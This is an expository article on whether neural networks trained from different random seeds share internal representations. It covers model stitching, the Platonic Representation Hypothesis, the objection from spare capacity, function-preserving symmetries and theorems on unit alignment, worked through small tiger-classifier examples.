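# How much of a neural network's representation is shared between training runs, and how much is left free by the task

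## The argument that good models must be alike, and the objection from spare capacity

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and outputs the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network scores well on some task. The weights start at random values, and the training examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with the same design and data but different seeds end with different weights.

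Do networks from different training runs end up with different internal workings? The answer matters to anyone who studies one network hoping to learn about others, and to neuroscientists who train networks on tasks and compare them with recordings from brains.

In an invented example, a network that picks out tigers has a layer of two units, one that responds to fur and one that responds to stripes. A photograph of a cat produces the activity (5, 0), a zebra (5, 5) and a tiger (10, 5). Each pair of numbers is the layer's representation of that photograph. A feature is a property of the input that the activity tracks, in this case fur or stripes. Each feature has its own unit here, but a feature can also lie along a direction, meaning a fixed weighted mix of several units. The network adds the two activities to get a tiger score and answers "tiger" if the score is above 12. The cat scores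 5, the zebra 10 and the tiger 15.

### Why successful networks might converge

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of any other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representation.

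They tested which view was nearer the truth with a technique called model stitching. They took the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, froze both, and trained only a small linear layer to join them. If the combined network still performs well, the upper layers can evidently use the output of the other network's lower layers. Image classifiers that started from different random weights could be joined at any layer with at most about three percentage points of added error. Lower layers that had learned from unlabelled photographs could also replace those of a network trained on labels, though this raised the error by up to five points. The lower layers of an untrained network did much worse, so the joining layer was not just learning the task by itself.

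Later work has made the result harder to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers at different depths and found that a late layer of one small network could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer finds a pattern of activity other than the one the upper layers normally receive, which happens to give similar outputs. Stitching shows that two networks are compatible, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

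*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends the Anna Karenina scenario with the hypothesis that networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, converge toward a single statistical model of the world behind the data. The paper supports this with a comparison of 78 vision models and with agreement scores between vision and language models. It also proposes three pressures to explain why convergence should happen.

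One reason to expect good models to be alike is the number of tasks they must perform. Each task and each training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Cao and Yamins had earlier called this the contravariance principle, which holds that harder goals have smaller sets of solutions. Many networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge that the original, informal principle did not mathematically define the difficulty of a task or the size of a set of solutions. If every network that solves task A also solves task B, then the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B, which is close to a tautology. It doesn't follow that the solutions to A resemble one another in every respect, since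 a network that solves A still solves it after an idle unit is added.

Greater size also pushes networks toward the same representation. If some representation is the best possible for a given training objective, two large networks can both come close to it, whereas two small ones may be unable to express it and may settle on different compromises.

Finally, training favours simple solutions. Huh and colleagues grant that two networks can fit the same training data and still differ inside, but they argue that a bias toward simple fits keeps a network with a billion parameters from building something overcomplicated and peculiar to itself. In their account, this bias comes partly from explicit devices such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), arises partly without any such device, and grows stronger with size. The case for convergence depends heavily on this claim, because more tasks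 and more capacity may explain why large networks would come to compute the same function, but they don't explain why the spare capacity in a layer would stay unused.

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems optimised to do well on many tasks, so a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. A system built for one purpose may be able to rely on shortcuts, including "effective representations detached from reality". The researchers also leave open whether their vision-language score, which reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, indicates strong or weak agreement.

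### The objection in steps

The objection from spare capacity is more general than the concession about narrow systems, because it applies to any layer with more capacity than its task requires.

1. A task scores a network on its outputs.
2. The outputs depend on a layer only through the part of its activity that later layers use.
3. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs and differ in the rest of their activity, at no cost to either.
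4. A layer with more units than the task requires has room for a good deal of such activity.
5. Different seeds may fill that room differently.
6. So success at a task is a reason to expect a shared core, and no reason to expect whole representations to match.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that two models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two representations can contain the same information about a task while discarding different details that the task does not need. Agreement on a fine-grained task guarantees agreement on any coarser one, but not the other way round. For example, two networks that carry the same information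 about an animal's species also carry the same information about whether it is a mammal, but networks that agree on whether it is a mammal may differ on its species. Agreement about the task guarantees agreement about everything in the input only when the task is to reconstruct the entire input.

Bansal and colleagues accept the underlying fact and count it in favour of their method. They observe that adding 1,000 useless random coordinates to a representation lowers its score on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among inputs in one network with those in another. Stitching is unaffected, because the joining layer can discard the useless coordinates. That is sensible for testing whether two networks hold the same useful content. But it also means that some of the best evidence for the Anna Karenina scenario comes from a test that excludes anything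 the upper layers don't need, which is where networks should differ if the objection is right.

Step 5 is easier to attack. The two networks need not fill their spare capacity at random, because they still learn from the same data. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to tell animals from man-made objects, and found that the first half of these networks' layers worked about as well in a ten-class network as that network's own layers. The result was the same when half the training labels were random. Presumably those layers had learned more about the photographs than a two-way choice required, and what they learned was shared across networks.

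### Three things that "surplus" can mean

Step 4 depends on what occupies the room. Give the layer in the tiger network a third unit.

It might be a copy of the fur unit. The network can then split the weight on fur equally between the two units, and the scores stay at 5, 10 and 15. The layer uses two units for one feature and contains no new information.

A spare unit might instead respond to grass in the background but have an outgoing weight of zero. The layer then contains extra information about the image, but no later layer uses it.

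The third unit might instead respond to orange colouring, which helps classify a few photographs that fur and stripes leave ambiguous. In another run it might respond to round ears and help with a few different photographs, giving the same overall accuracy. Step 3 does not cover this case, because deleting either unit would lower accuracy slightly, even though a network could use a different one instead. The two networks would differ internally and make different mistakes.

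The copy and the unread unit are easy to confuse because a network can do without either. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them. It calls a unit redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the layer, and prunable if deleting it leaves the output about the same. The grass unit is prunable but not redundant. The fur unit's copy is redundant but not prunable if the fur unit and the copy have outgoing weights of 50 and −49. These weights still add up to 1, so every score is unchanged, but deleting the copy raises the tiger's score from 15 to 505.

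In their experiments, the task did not determine whether the extra units were prunable or redundant. They widened AlexNet, an early image classifier, under two schemes for setting the initial weights. The extra width went largely into prunable units with one scheme and largely into redundant units with the other. More recently, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats adding, duplicating and rescaling features as general operations that change a layer but preserve its function.

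The distinction affects how well a preference for simplicity can answer the objection. Weight decay should silence the grass unit, because the penalty shrinks its incoming weights and the task does nothing to restore them, but it doesn't remove copies. For example, a unit with one incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 multiplies a positive input by 4, and the usual penalty on its squared weights is 2² + 2² = 8. Two copies whose weights are all √2 each multiply the input by 2, for a total of 4, and their combined penalty is also 8, so weight decay doesn't favor one unit over two.

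### What "shared" can mean

Even when spare capacity is accounted for, two networks can agree in one sense but not in another. Comparing the original tiger layer with two variants illustrates this.

| Layer | Cat | Zebra | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0) | (5, 5) | (10, 5) |
| Rotated | (4, 3) | (1, 7) | (5, 10) |
| Stretched | (5, 0) | (5, 50) | (10, 50) |

The rotated layer turns every vector of the original through the same angle, about 37 degrees. Its first unit computes 0.8 × fur − 0.6 × stripes, and its second computes 0.6 × fur + 0.8 × stripes. The distances between photographs are the same in both layers: cat to zebra is 5, zebra to tiger is 5, and cat to tiger is about 7.1. The inner products are also the same, so the two layers have the same similarity matrix, the table of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. The next layer can recover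 the same tiger scores by weighting the two units 0.2 and 1.4 instead of equally. But no unit in one layer matches a unit in the other. The original stripes unit did not respond to the cat, while both rotated units do. The rotated layer still represents fur and stripes, but each is now a direction that combines both units.

In the stretched layer, the stripes unit is ten times as strong. Each unit still matches its original perfectly, up to scale, but the distances between animals do not all match. The distance from cat to zebra has grown from 5 to 50, while the distance from zebra to tiger is still 5.

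"Shared" might mean at least four things. Two networks may have the same units, up to order and scale. They may have the same feature directions, even if different units carry them. They may span the same subspace, so that a linear map turns one layer into the other, even if the two networks divide that subspace into different features. Or the distances between inputs may be the same in both networks. Yamins and Nayebi call agreement up to a linear map plus a constant "weak alignment" and agreement between single units "strong alignment".

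The linear sense of similarity can be too permissive. Klabunde and colleagues report the criticism that when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, a linear map can turn any full-rank representation into any other, so the comparison can't tell them apart. This problem is most likely to affect wide layers with spare units.

Surplus units also affect each sense of similarity differently. Copying the fur unit leaves the subspace unchanged, but fur now counts twice, so the distance from zebra to tiger rises from 5 to about 7.1. Adding the grass unit enlarges the subspace as well. Measures of similarity also disagree in trained networks. When Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained on labels with one trained without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching never lowered accuracy by more than three points.

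Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the current dispute over the Platonic hypothesis comes from mixing such criteria. They rank the criteria by strength, with one stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The hypothesis asserts the strongest criterion, agreement on all distances. Huh and colleagues supported it with evidence for one of the weakest, overlap between nearest neighbours, which measures whether two models place the same few inputs closest to a given one. Distorting all distances while keeping their order can lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours.

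Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the agreement that chance alone produces in wide and deep networks. Local neighbourhoods still matched after the correction, but the earlier evidence that the overall geometry converges largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can itself remove a trend towards convergence when it uses the best-matching pair of layers, and they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

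## Mathematical proof that one function permits many representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much two networks with the same outputs can differ internally. They did this for two-layer linear networks, the simplest kind that has an internal representation. Each unit in such a network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, without applying a nonlinear function to it.

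Such a network multiplies an input by a matrix (a table) of incoming weights, W₁, to get the activity of a hidden layer. It then multiplies that activity by a matrix of outgoing weights, W₂, to get the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, and each pair gives the hidden layer different activity.

Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest possible squared error on a training set. It holds for any training data and any method of finding the weights, provided the hidden layer has at least as many units as the input or the output, whichever is smaller.

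### The free terms in a linear network

The formula sorts the directions of the input space by their role in the training data. Suppose a linear tiger network receives three numbers for each photograph, measuring fur, stripes and snow. The training photographs show a cat (5, 0, 0), a zebra (5, 5, 0) and a tiger (10, 5, 0). The target is fur plus stripes, so the correct scores are 5, 10 and 15.

The sum of fur and stripes is a relevant direction, because the target depends on it. The difference, fur minus stripes, is irrelevant, because it varies between photographs (5, 0 and 5) but the target doesn't depend on it. Snow is unobserved, because no training photograph contains any.

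The optimal weights always have this form:

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

The data fix V, S and U, which together describe the best linear map from inputs to targets. V holds the relevant input directions, U holds the output directions that they drive, and S holds the strength of each connection. Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input. H is the hidden activity on the training set, I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and the superscript + marks an inverse, or the nearest thing to one. The other symbols stand for choices that the data leave open, except for Ψ:

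- Q places the relevant directions in the hidden layer. It can be any matrix that keeps them distinct, so it may rotate them or stretch one more than another.
- Γ₁ sends irrelevant directions into the hidden layer. It is free apart from one constraint, which concerns Ψ.
- Γ₂ sends unobserved directions into the hidden layer, and is completely free.
- Γ₃ sets the outgoing weights from hidden directions that no training input activates, and is completely free.
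- Ψ cancels any irrelevant activity that overlaps with the relevant activity. The other terms determine it. For the cancellation to work, at least as many irrelevant dimensions must land outside the relevant part of the hidden layer as land inside it.

Three versions of the tiger network, each with two hidden units, show these terms at work.

| Layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Outgoing weights | Cat | Zebra | Tiger |
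|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | fur + stripes | silent | 1 and any number | (5, 0) | (10, 0) | (15, 0) |
| Idle unit | fur + stripes | 10 × (fur − stripes) | 1 and 0 | (5, 50) | (10, 0) | (15, 50) |
| Leaky | 2 × fur | fur − stripes | 1 and −1 | (10, 5) | (10, 0) | (20, 5) |

All three layers produce the correct scores, but their similarity matrices differ. In the lean layer, the zebra and the tiger are the most similar pair, with an inner product of 150, compared with 75 for the cat and the tiger. Adding the idle unit leaves the zebra-tiger product at 150 but raises the cat-tiger product to 2,575. In the leaky layer, unit 1 mixes the relevant direction with the irrelevant one, and the outgoing weight of −1 (the Ψ term) subtracts the irrelevant part. A one-unit layer couldn't leak this way because it would have no second unit to subtract.

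Only Q and Γ₁ affect the similarity matrix on the training photographs, because those photographs contain no snow. If the task had required separate scores for fur and stripes, both directions would be relevant and Γ₁ would have no effect. But Q could still stretch one direction more than the other, so a more demanding task reduces the freedom in a linear network's representation without removing it.

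### Hidden activity in the shape of an elephant

Braun and colleagues illustrated how little the function restricts the hidden layer with a task in which a linear network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Each item enters as a random vector, and the target lists the branches of the hierarchy to which it belongs. They found optimal weights for which the items' hidden activity, when plotted, forms the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix then has a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy.

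This freedom undermines some common ways of comparing networks. In another test, the researchers randomly varied the weights of small networks (6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, with 4 training examples) while keeping the outputs on the training data optimal. A linear decoder that could at first read the correct answer from the hidden layer soon failed, although the network's own answers hadn't changed. Correlations between the similarity matrices of two such networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

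Linear prediction of one layer's activity from another's was also misleading. It worked best when the source layer carried both relevant and irrelevant directions, even if the two networks computed different functions. It worked worst from a lean layer, which carries only relevant directions, to a layer that also carried irrelevant ones. The tiger table shows why, since the idle-unit layer contains everything in the lean layer but also carries fur minus stripes, which the lean layer lacks.

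The researchers then trained a nonlinear network to classify images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The network had 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. After training, they adjusted its weights so that its hidden activity on 1,024 training images, taken together, resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

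The second elephant is weaker evidence than the first. The optimisation preserved only the winning label for each training image, so the scores behind the labels and the answers on new images could change. The layer also had about a hundred units for each of the ten labels. However, the researchers could also replace the digit network's similarity matrix with one unrelated to the task, using only changes that preserve the network's outputs exactly.

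### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, the same three researchers and Marvin Theiss studied such exact changes in networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. They require the output to stay the same for every input, not only for the training data. They list many permitted changes to the weights, but the effect of each on the hidden activity is some combination of three operations and their reversals.

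1. Adding a feature, as with the unread grass unit in the tiger network. A group of identical new units also works if their outgoing weights sum to zero.
2. Duplicating a feature, as with the copy of the fur unit.
3. Scaling a feature. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its activity ten times as strong, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 restores the output.

Some features survive all three operations. Theiss and colleagues call a class of units essential if its combined outgoing weight, after correction for scale, is not zero. Every network that these operations can produce must keep at least one unit from each essential class. With some nonlinear functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, the essential features themselves therefore persist, up to scale. With ReLU, a unit that is active on one side of a boundary can also be replaced by a mirror image that is active on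 the other side, provided that other units compensate for the difference. This replacement preserves the boundary but may not preserve the feature.

The theorem gives limited mathematical support for a shared core, because it compares only networks that compute exactly the same function and that the catalogued changes can turn into one another. Theiss and colleagues don't prove that their catalogue contains every change that preserves a function, and they don't treat deeper networks, where one layer can compensate for another. Networks that compute the same function may therefore differ more in their representations than these results imply.

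### Essential and auxiliary parts of the similarity matrix

The inner product between two inputs is a sum over units, in which each unit contributes the product of its responses to the two inputs. The similarity matrix therefore splits into two sums:

HᵀH = Σ γ f fᵀ + Σ γ u uᵀ

The first sum is the essential part, which comes from features f that the function needs, and the second is the auxiliary part, which comes from features u that it doesn't need. The weight γ of a feature is the sum of the squared scales of its copies, so four copies at scale 1 count as much as one copy at scale 2. In ReLU networks, scaling can give these weights any positive values. The similarity matrix can therefore change even without an auxiliary part, if one essential feature is scaled up and another is scaled down.

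A small example shows how strong the effect can be. The three inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden layer has one needed unit, whose responses to them are 1, 1 and 0. The product of its responses is 1 for the first and second inputs and 0 for the other two pairs, so the off-diagonal similarities (first–second, first–third, second–third) are (1, 0, 0).

Adding a unit that responds (0, 2, 2) and has an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the output for any input. The new unit contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity of the second and third inputs and nothing to the other pairs, so the similarities become (1, 0, 4). The correlation between the old list and the new one is about −0.28. Someone comparing the two networks by this common score would conclude that they represent the inputs in somewhat opposite ways, even though they compute the same function and share the unit needed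 to compute it.

Theiss and colleagues did the same with 1,000 trained networks, each with two ReLU units, on the XOR problem, in which the network must report whether two inputs have opposite signs. The 296 runs that reached a near-perfect score fell into six types of solution in two families. The two families give the same answers on the four training points but compute different functions elsewhere, and their similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated. Even with only two hidden units, the random starting weights determined which solution a network learned.

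They then took a network from one family and added a hidden unit from the other, with an outgoing weight of zero. As they duplicated and strengthened the added unit, the network's similarity matrix moved towards the other family's. The essential part of the matrix remained nearly uncorrelated with the other family's matrix, and the auxiliary part matched it almost perfectly.

### How the freedom grows with width

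Theiss and colleagues measure how much a network's similarity matrix can change while its function stays fixed. They choose a reference matrix, which might come from another network or from brain recordings, and ask which correlations with it a layer of a given width can attain. For ReLU and similar units, they prove that the range of attainable correlations grows with every extra unit until it reaches a limit.

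Adding a unit can't shrink the range of scores, because the extra unit can always output zero. The range must grow if some much wider layer scores higher than the best score at the current width. The wider layer's similarity matrix is a sum of contributions from single units, so at least one unit's contribution must raise the score. Adding that unit alone to the narrower layer, with an outgoing weight of zero and a suitable strength, brings the score above the old best. The same argument in reverse shows that adding a unit can lower the worst score.

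The limits depend on the test inputs, the reference and the type of unit, but not on the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues therefore doubt the contravariance principle's claim that harder tasks alone can make representations converge. If the test inputs meet a condition on their rank, the limits are −1 and 1 for every reference, so the network can come arbitrarily close to perfect agreement or perfect disagreement with any similarity matrix.

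For P test inputs, this full range is available once the layer has

minimum width + P(P − 1)/2 − 1

units, where the minimum width is the smallest number that the catalogued changes can leave without altering the function. With 100 inputs, that means 4,949 extra units. The number comes from counting pairs. There are P(P − 1)/2 similarities between different inputs, and a correlation ignores their average, which leaves one fewer degree of freedom. By a classical theorem of Carathéodory, combining many units' contributions never requires more units than there are degrees of freedom.

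With three inputs, the formula gives two extra units. In the example above, these could respond (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), which changes the similarities from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 4, 4). The correlation between those two lists is exactly −1. The formula gives enough units for any reference, so a particular reference may need fewer. In this example, a single added unit that responds (1, 1, 5) would also produce a correlation of −1.

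The rank condition requires the matrix of test inputs, with a 1 appended to each input, to have rank P. This means that no test input can be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. Inputs with many components, such as photographs, almost always meet the condition if the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of components.

When the condition fails, a network cannot match some references. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and in the reference −1 and 1 are similar to each other while 0 is unlike either. A ReLU unit that is active at −1 and at 1 must also be active at 0, halfway between them. Theiss and colleagues show that no ReLU network of any width can correlate positively with this reference.

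A larger set of test inputs doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 inputs, the formula requires almost 50 million extra units, far more than a normal layer has, but a network needs far fewer to imitate another network with the same type of unit. It can add copies of all the other network's hidden units, give the copies outgoing weights of zero, and turn down the activity of its own needed units while turning up their outgoing weights. If the two layers start with equal widths, doubling one of them is enough, however many inputs the test uses. The imitation doesn't require the rank condition or any resemblance between the two functions.

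### What removes the freedom

All these constructions rely on features that are unnecessary for the output or stronger than necessary. A preference for small weights or weak activity discourages both.

For linear networks, Braun and colleagues consider the weights that solve the task with the smallest sum of squares. This restriction removes Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃ and Ψ from the formula. The only freedom left is in Q, which can be any rotation or reflection. The training data therefore determine the similarity matrix completely, though individual units can still differ, as in the rotated tiger layer.

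Another possible constraint is to minimise the representation norm, which is the sum of the squared hidden activities on the training set and the squared outgoing weights. This also gives a unique similarity matrix, but usually not the same one as minimising the weights. In the hierarchy task, minimising the representation norm produced similarities that rise as items get closer in the tree, whereas minimising the weights produced a blend of the hierarchy and the similarities among the raw inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different similarity matrices if one has minimal weights and the other has minimal representation norm. The two matrices are the same if the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

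In nonlinear networks, minimising the weights also eliminates the auxiliary part, provided the essential units alone can produce the whole function at the given width. The similarity matrix then weights each essential feature by the size of its contribution to the output. Weight decay doesn't favour one unit over two weaker copies, but at minimum norm both give the same similarity matrix. For example, a unit that multiplies a positive input x by 2 contributes (2x)² = 4x² to the inner product of that input with itself. Two copies that each multiply x by √2 contribute 2x² + 2x², which is also 4x².

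The similarity matrix isn't always unique even then. For ReLU units, Theiss and colleagues prove that it is unique if the products of outgoing and incoming weights for the essential classes are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of them cancels to zero. The tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, violates this condition. It can be built from three ReLU units that face right or three that face left, and both versions are optimal but have different similarity matrices. With six or more units, the network can also blend the two versions in any proportion, which gives a continuous range of equally optimal matrices.

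The representation norm may have no minimum. If a needed unit is silent on every test input, its activity adds nothing to the norm. The network can then keep increasing the unit's incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weights, and the norm will keep falling.

A network might minimise either quantity because doing so makes it robust to noise, but this depends on where the noise enters. Braun and colleagues first add random noise to the inputs of a linear network. The noise passes through both layers, so the expected error depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise therefore favours some functions over others but doesn't constrain how the hidden layer represents the training data.

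Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in an outgoing weight changes the output in proportion to the unit's activity, and an error in an incoming weight changes it in proportion to the unit's outgoing weights. When the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected extra error grows with the representation norm, which is the sum of the squared activities and the squared outgoing weights. The linear networks that best withstand weight noise are therefore those with the unique, task-specific similarity matrix.

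Requiring good generalisation doesn't remove this freedom, because the error on new data also depends only on W₂W₁. A linear network can therefore achieve the lowest possible error on a second dataset and still have an arbitrary hidden representation of the first.

These conclusions largely carried over to ReLU networks trained on MNIST. The researchers trained a network from each of eight sets of random weights, then altered each network in four ways that preserve its function on the training images.

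| Alteration | Extra harm from input noise | Extra harm from weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled units | No | Yes |
| Added units with zero outgoing weights | No | Yes |
| Duplicated units | No | Yes, but less |
| Changed weights from unobserved input directions | Yes | No |

With almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the error on new images. Weight noise harmed layers with duplicated units less than the other expanded layers because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

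The theorems and the elephants show which representations a network can have while computing the same function, but not which ones training produces. The formula for linear networks covers every optimal solution, including those that no training method would find, and the researchers produced the MNIST elephants by optimising for them. Before that, ordinary training from small initial weights gave the same network a similarity matrix that reflected the digit classes. Braun and colleagues note that their results fit the view that gradient descent has a built-in bias towards certain solutions, but they don't test whether that bias is strong enough to determine the representation.

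Some evidence suggests that training doesn't remove all of this freedom. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with four ReLU units that encode points on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart and can rotate together by any angle. A linear readout that rotates with them recovers every point perfectly, but the similarity between the encodings of two points 90 degrees apart varies from 0 to 0.5 as the units rotate.

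A penalty on the weights can't select one angle, because rotating all the weights together leaves their sizes unchanged. The minimum-norm theorem for nonlinear networks doesn't apply here either, because the units form opposing pairs that each contribute a purely linear function, so no class of units counts as essential. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth find that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and a penalty on the energy a code uses can each make such codes drift. The codes' similarity matrices then drift too, and the same effects appear in networks that learn to encode images.

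## Proof that a hard task can force units to match, and the dispute over its conditions

Most of the freedom described so far comes from units that the output doesn't need. If a task needed nearly every unit in a layer, little of that freedom would be left. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for networks of ReLU or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU). Their theorems apply to single units as well as subspaces, so when the theorems' conditions hold, they rule out even the rotated tiger layer.

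### Used units and the difficulty of a task

The theorems compare the weighted sums that units compute before applying the nonlinearity. Networks A and B are linearly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns A's sums into B's without losing information. They are unit-aligned if the sums match one to one, ignoring their order and, for ReLU, their scale.

A ReLU unit counts as used if it meets three conditions:

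- Its weighted sum is negative for some task inputs and positive for others, so the nonlinearity makes a difference.
- The next layer gives its activity a weight other than zero.
- No other counted unit switches on and off at the same boundary.

The unread grass unit from the tiger network fails the second condition. The fur unit and its copy share a boundary, so they count as one unit. A unit whose weighted sum is always positive fails the first condition, because it behaves like a linear unit.

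Yamins and Nayebi then define the difficulty of a task for a given layer as m, the fewest used units with which any network of the same general design can reduce the error to a chosen level. Demanding a lower error can raise m but never lower it. A particular trained network may use more than m units.

### Why a kink prevents units from mixing

Suppose network A has one ReLU unit for fur and one for stripes, while network B uses the weighted sums from the rotated tiger layer, 0.8 × fur − 0.6 × stripes and 0.6 × fur + 0.8 × stripes. Three photographs have the same stripes but different amounts of fur. Fur is measured from a threshold, so its value can be negative.

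| Photograph | A's sums | A after ReLU | B's sums | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fur | (−5, 10) | (0, 10) | (−10, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Some fur | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (−6, 8) | (0, 8) |
| Much fur | (5, 10) | (5, 10) | (−2, 11) | (0, 11) |

Before the nonlinearity, the two layers are perfectly linearly aligned. After it, A's layer gives the same output for little fur and some fur, so A's next layer must too. B's second unit still has equally spaced values for the three photographs. If B's next layer uses that unit, no linear map can turn A's next layer into B's. The two networks can therefore be linearly aligned at both layers only if that unit is unused.

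This problem did not arise in the original rotated tiger layer because none of its weighted sums was negative for the cat, the zebra or the tiger. ReLU therefore left every value unchanged, and the next layer could undo the rotation.

The general proof uses the same idea. The next layer's weighted sums have a kink, a jump in slope, where the input crosses a used unit's boundary. A linear map that loses no information can't remove a kink, so if the networks are linearly aligned before and after the nonlinearity, B must have a kink wherever A has one. Two weighted sums that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other, so each used unit in A has its own partner in B. Softplus has no kink, so the proof uses curvature to identify each unit instead, and the partners then match in scale too.

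### The m/d bound

Any network that solves the task has at least m used units in the layer, and each has a partner. If the layer has d units in total, then

aligned fraction ≥ m/d.

If a task requires a network to use at least 3,000 units and the layer has 4,000, at least 75% of the layer's units match. If the layer has 8,000 units, the guaranteed share for the same task falls to 37.5%, which is still 3,000 units. These figures are minimums. If the wider network used 6,000 units and met the theorem's conditions, all 6,000 would match.

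Those conditions are demanding because the linear map from A to B can't lose information, so everything that varies independently in A's layer must be linearly recoverable from B's. If A has a unit that tracks grass but that later layers don't use, and nothing in B tracks grass, the layers aren't linearly aligned and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also doesn't apply if one tiger network relies on orange colouring and another relies on round ears. Both might need three used units, but m is the number of units the task needs and doesn't restrict which features they carry. The theorem assumes that the networks share a space, and shows that they must then divide it into the same units.

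Separately trained networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for errors:

aligned fraction ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the typical errors of the linear maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ is the size of B's outgoing weights from the earlier layer. The constant κ depends on the set of networks under comparison and on how close two units must be to count as a match. The proof shows that κ is positive but doesn't give its value, so the formula can't yet produce a percentage for a real pair of networks. The formula does imply that if these errors shrink towards zero during training, all the units the task requires will eventually match.

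### How alignment spreads back from the last layer

The bound assumes that networks are already linearly aligned at two adjacent layers. A second theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, addresses why they would be aligned. It assumes linear alignment only at the last layer compared, and shows that the units in all the earlier layers then match as well.

The proof works backwards through the layers. Each step starts from a layer where the weighted sums in networks A and B already match. Each network computes these sums by adding up nonlinear units in the layer before. Every unit in A contributes a bend in a particular place, so B must contain a unit that bends there too. Under some further conditions, a unit's bends determine its whole weighted sum as a function of the original input. This aligns the earlier layer, and the argument repeats one layer further back.

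The theorem requires every layer to be minimal, meaning that every unit is used, none is a copy of another, and each has part of its boundary that no other unit shares. It permits exceptions, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being one.

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which helped with the proofs, found one such exception after several hours. In it, two small softplus networks always give the same output but have different units in both hidden layers. This example works only if one weight is exactly −1 and two others are exactly zero. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could favour such exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it does, but see no immediate reason why it should.

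A version of the proof for approximate agreement is less useful in deep networks, because a mismatch at the last layer can grow by some factor with each layer back. If that factor were 2, the squared error in the bound would be about a million times as large after ten layers, and the guarantee would probably be too loose to be useful.

The larger difficulty is that the zippering theorem assumes minimal networks. This excludes layers with unread or duplicate units, the subject of the objection from spare capacity. Unless hard tasks also produce minimal networks, the theorem does not support the claim that they produce matching ones.

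### What happens between seeds

Yamins and Nayebi illustrate zippering with an experiment from *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025). The experiment compared AlexNet-like networks that had softplus units and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. Yamins and Nayebi describe the networks as trained to categorise images, but Thobani and colleagues used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent altered versions of the same image similarly.

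They recorded each network's responses to 10,000 photographs, fitted linear maps between networks on 80% of the photographs and tested the maps on the rest. At every layer, one network's weighted sums were close to a linear function of the other's. Linear prediction was only moderately accurate after the nonlinearity, especially in the middle layers, but the next layer's weighted sums agreed closely again.

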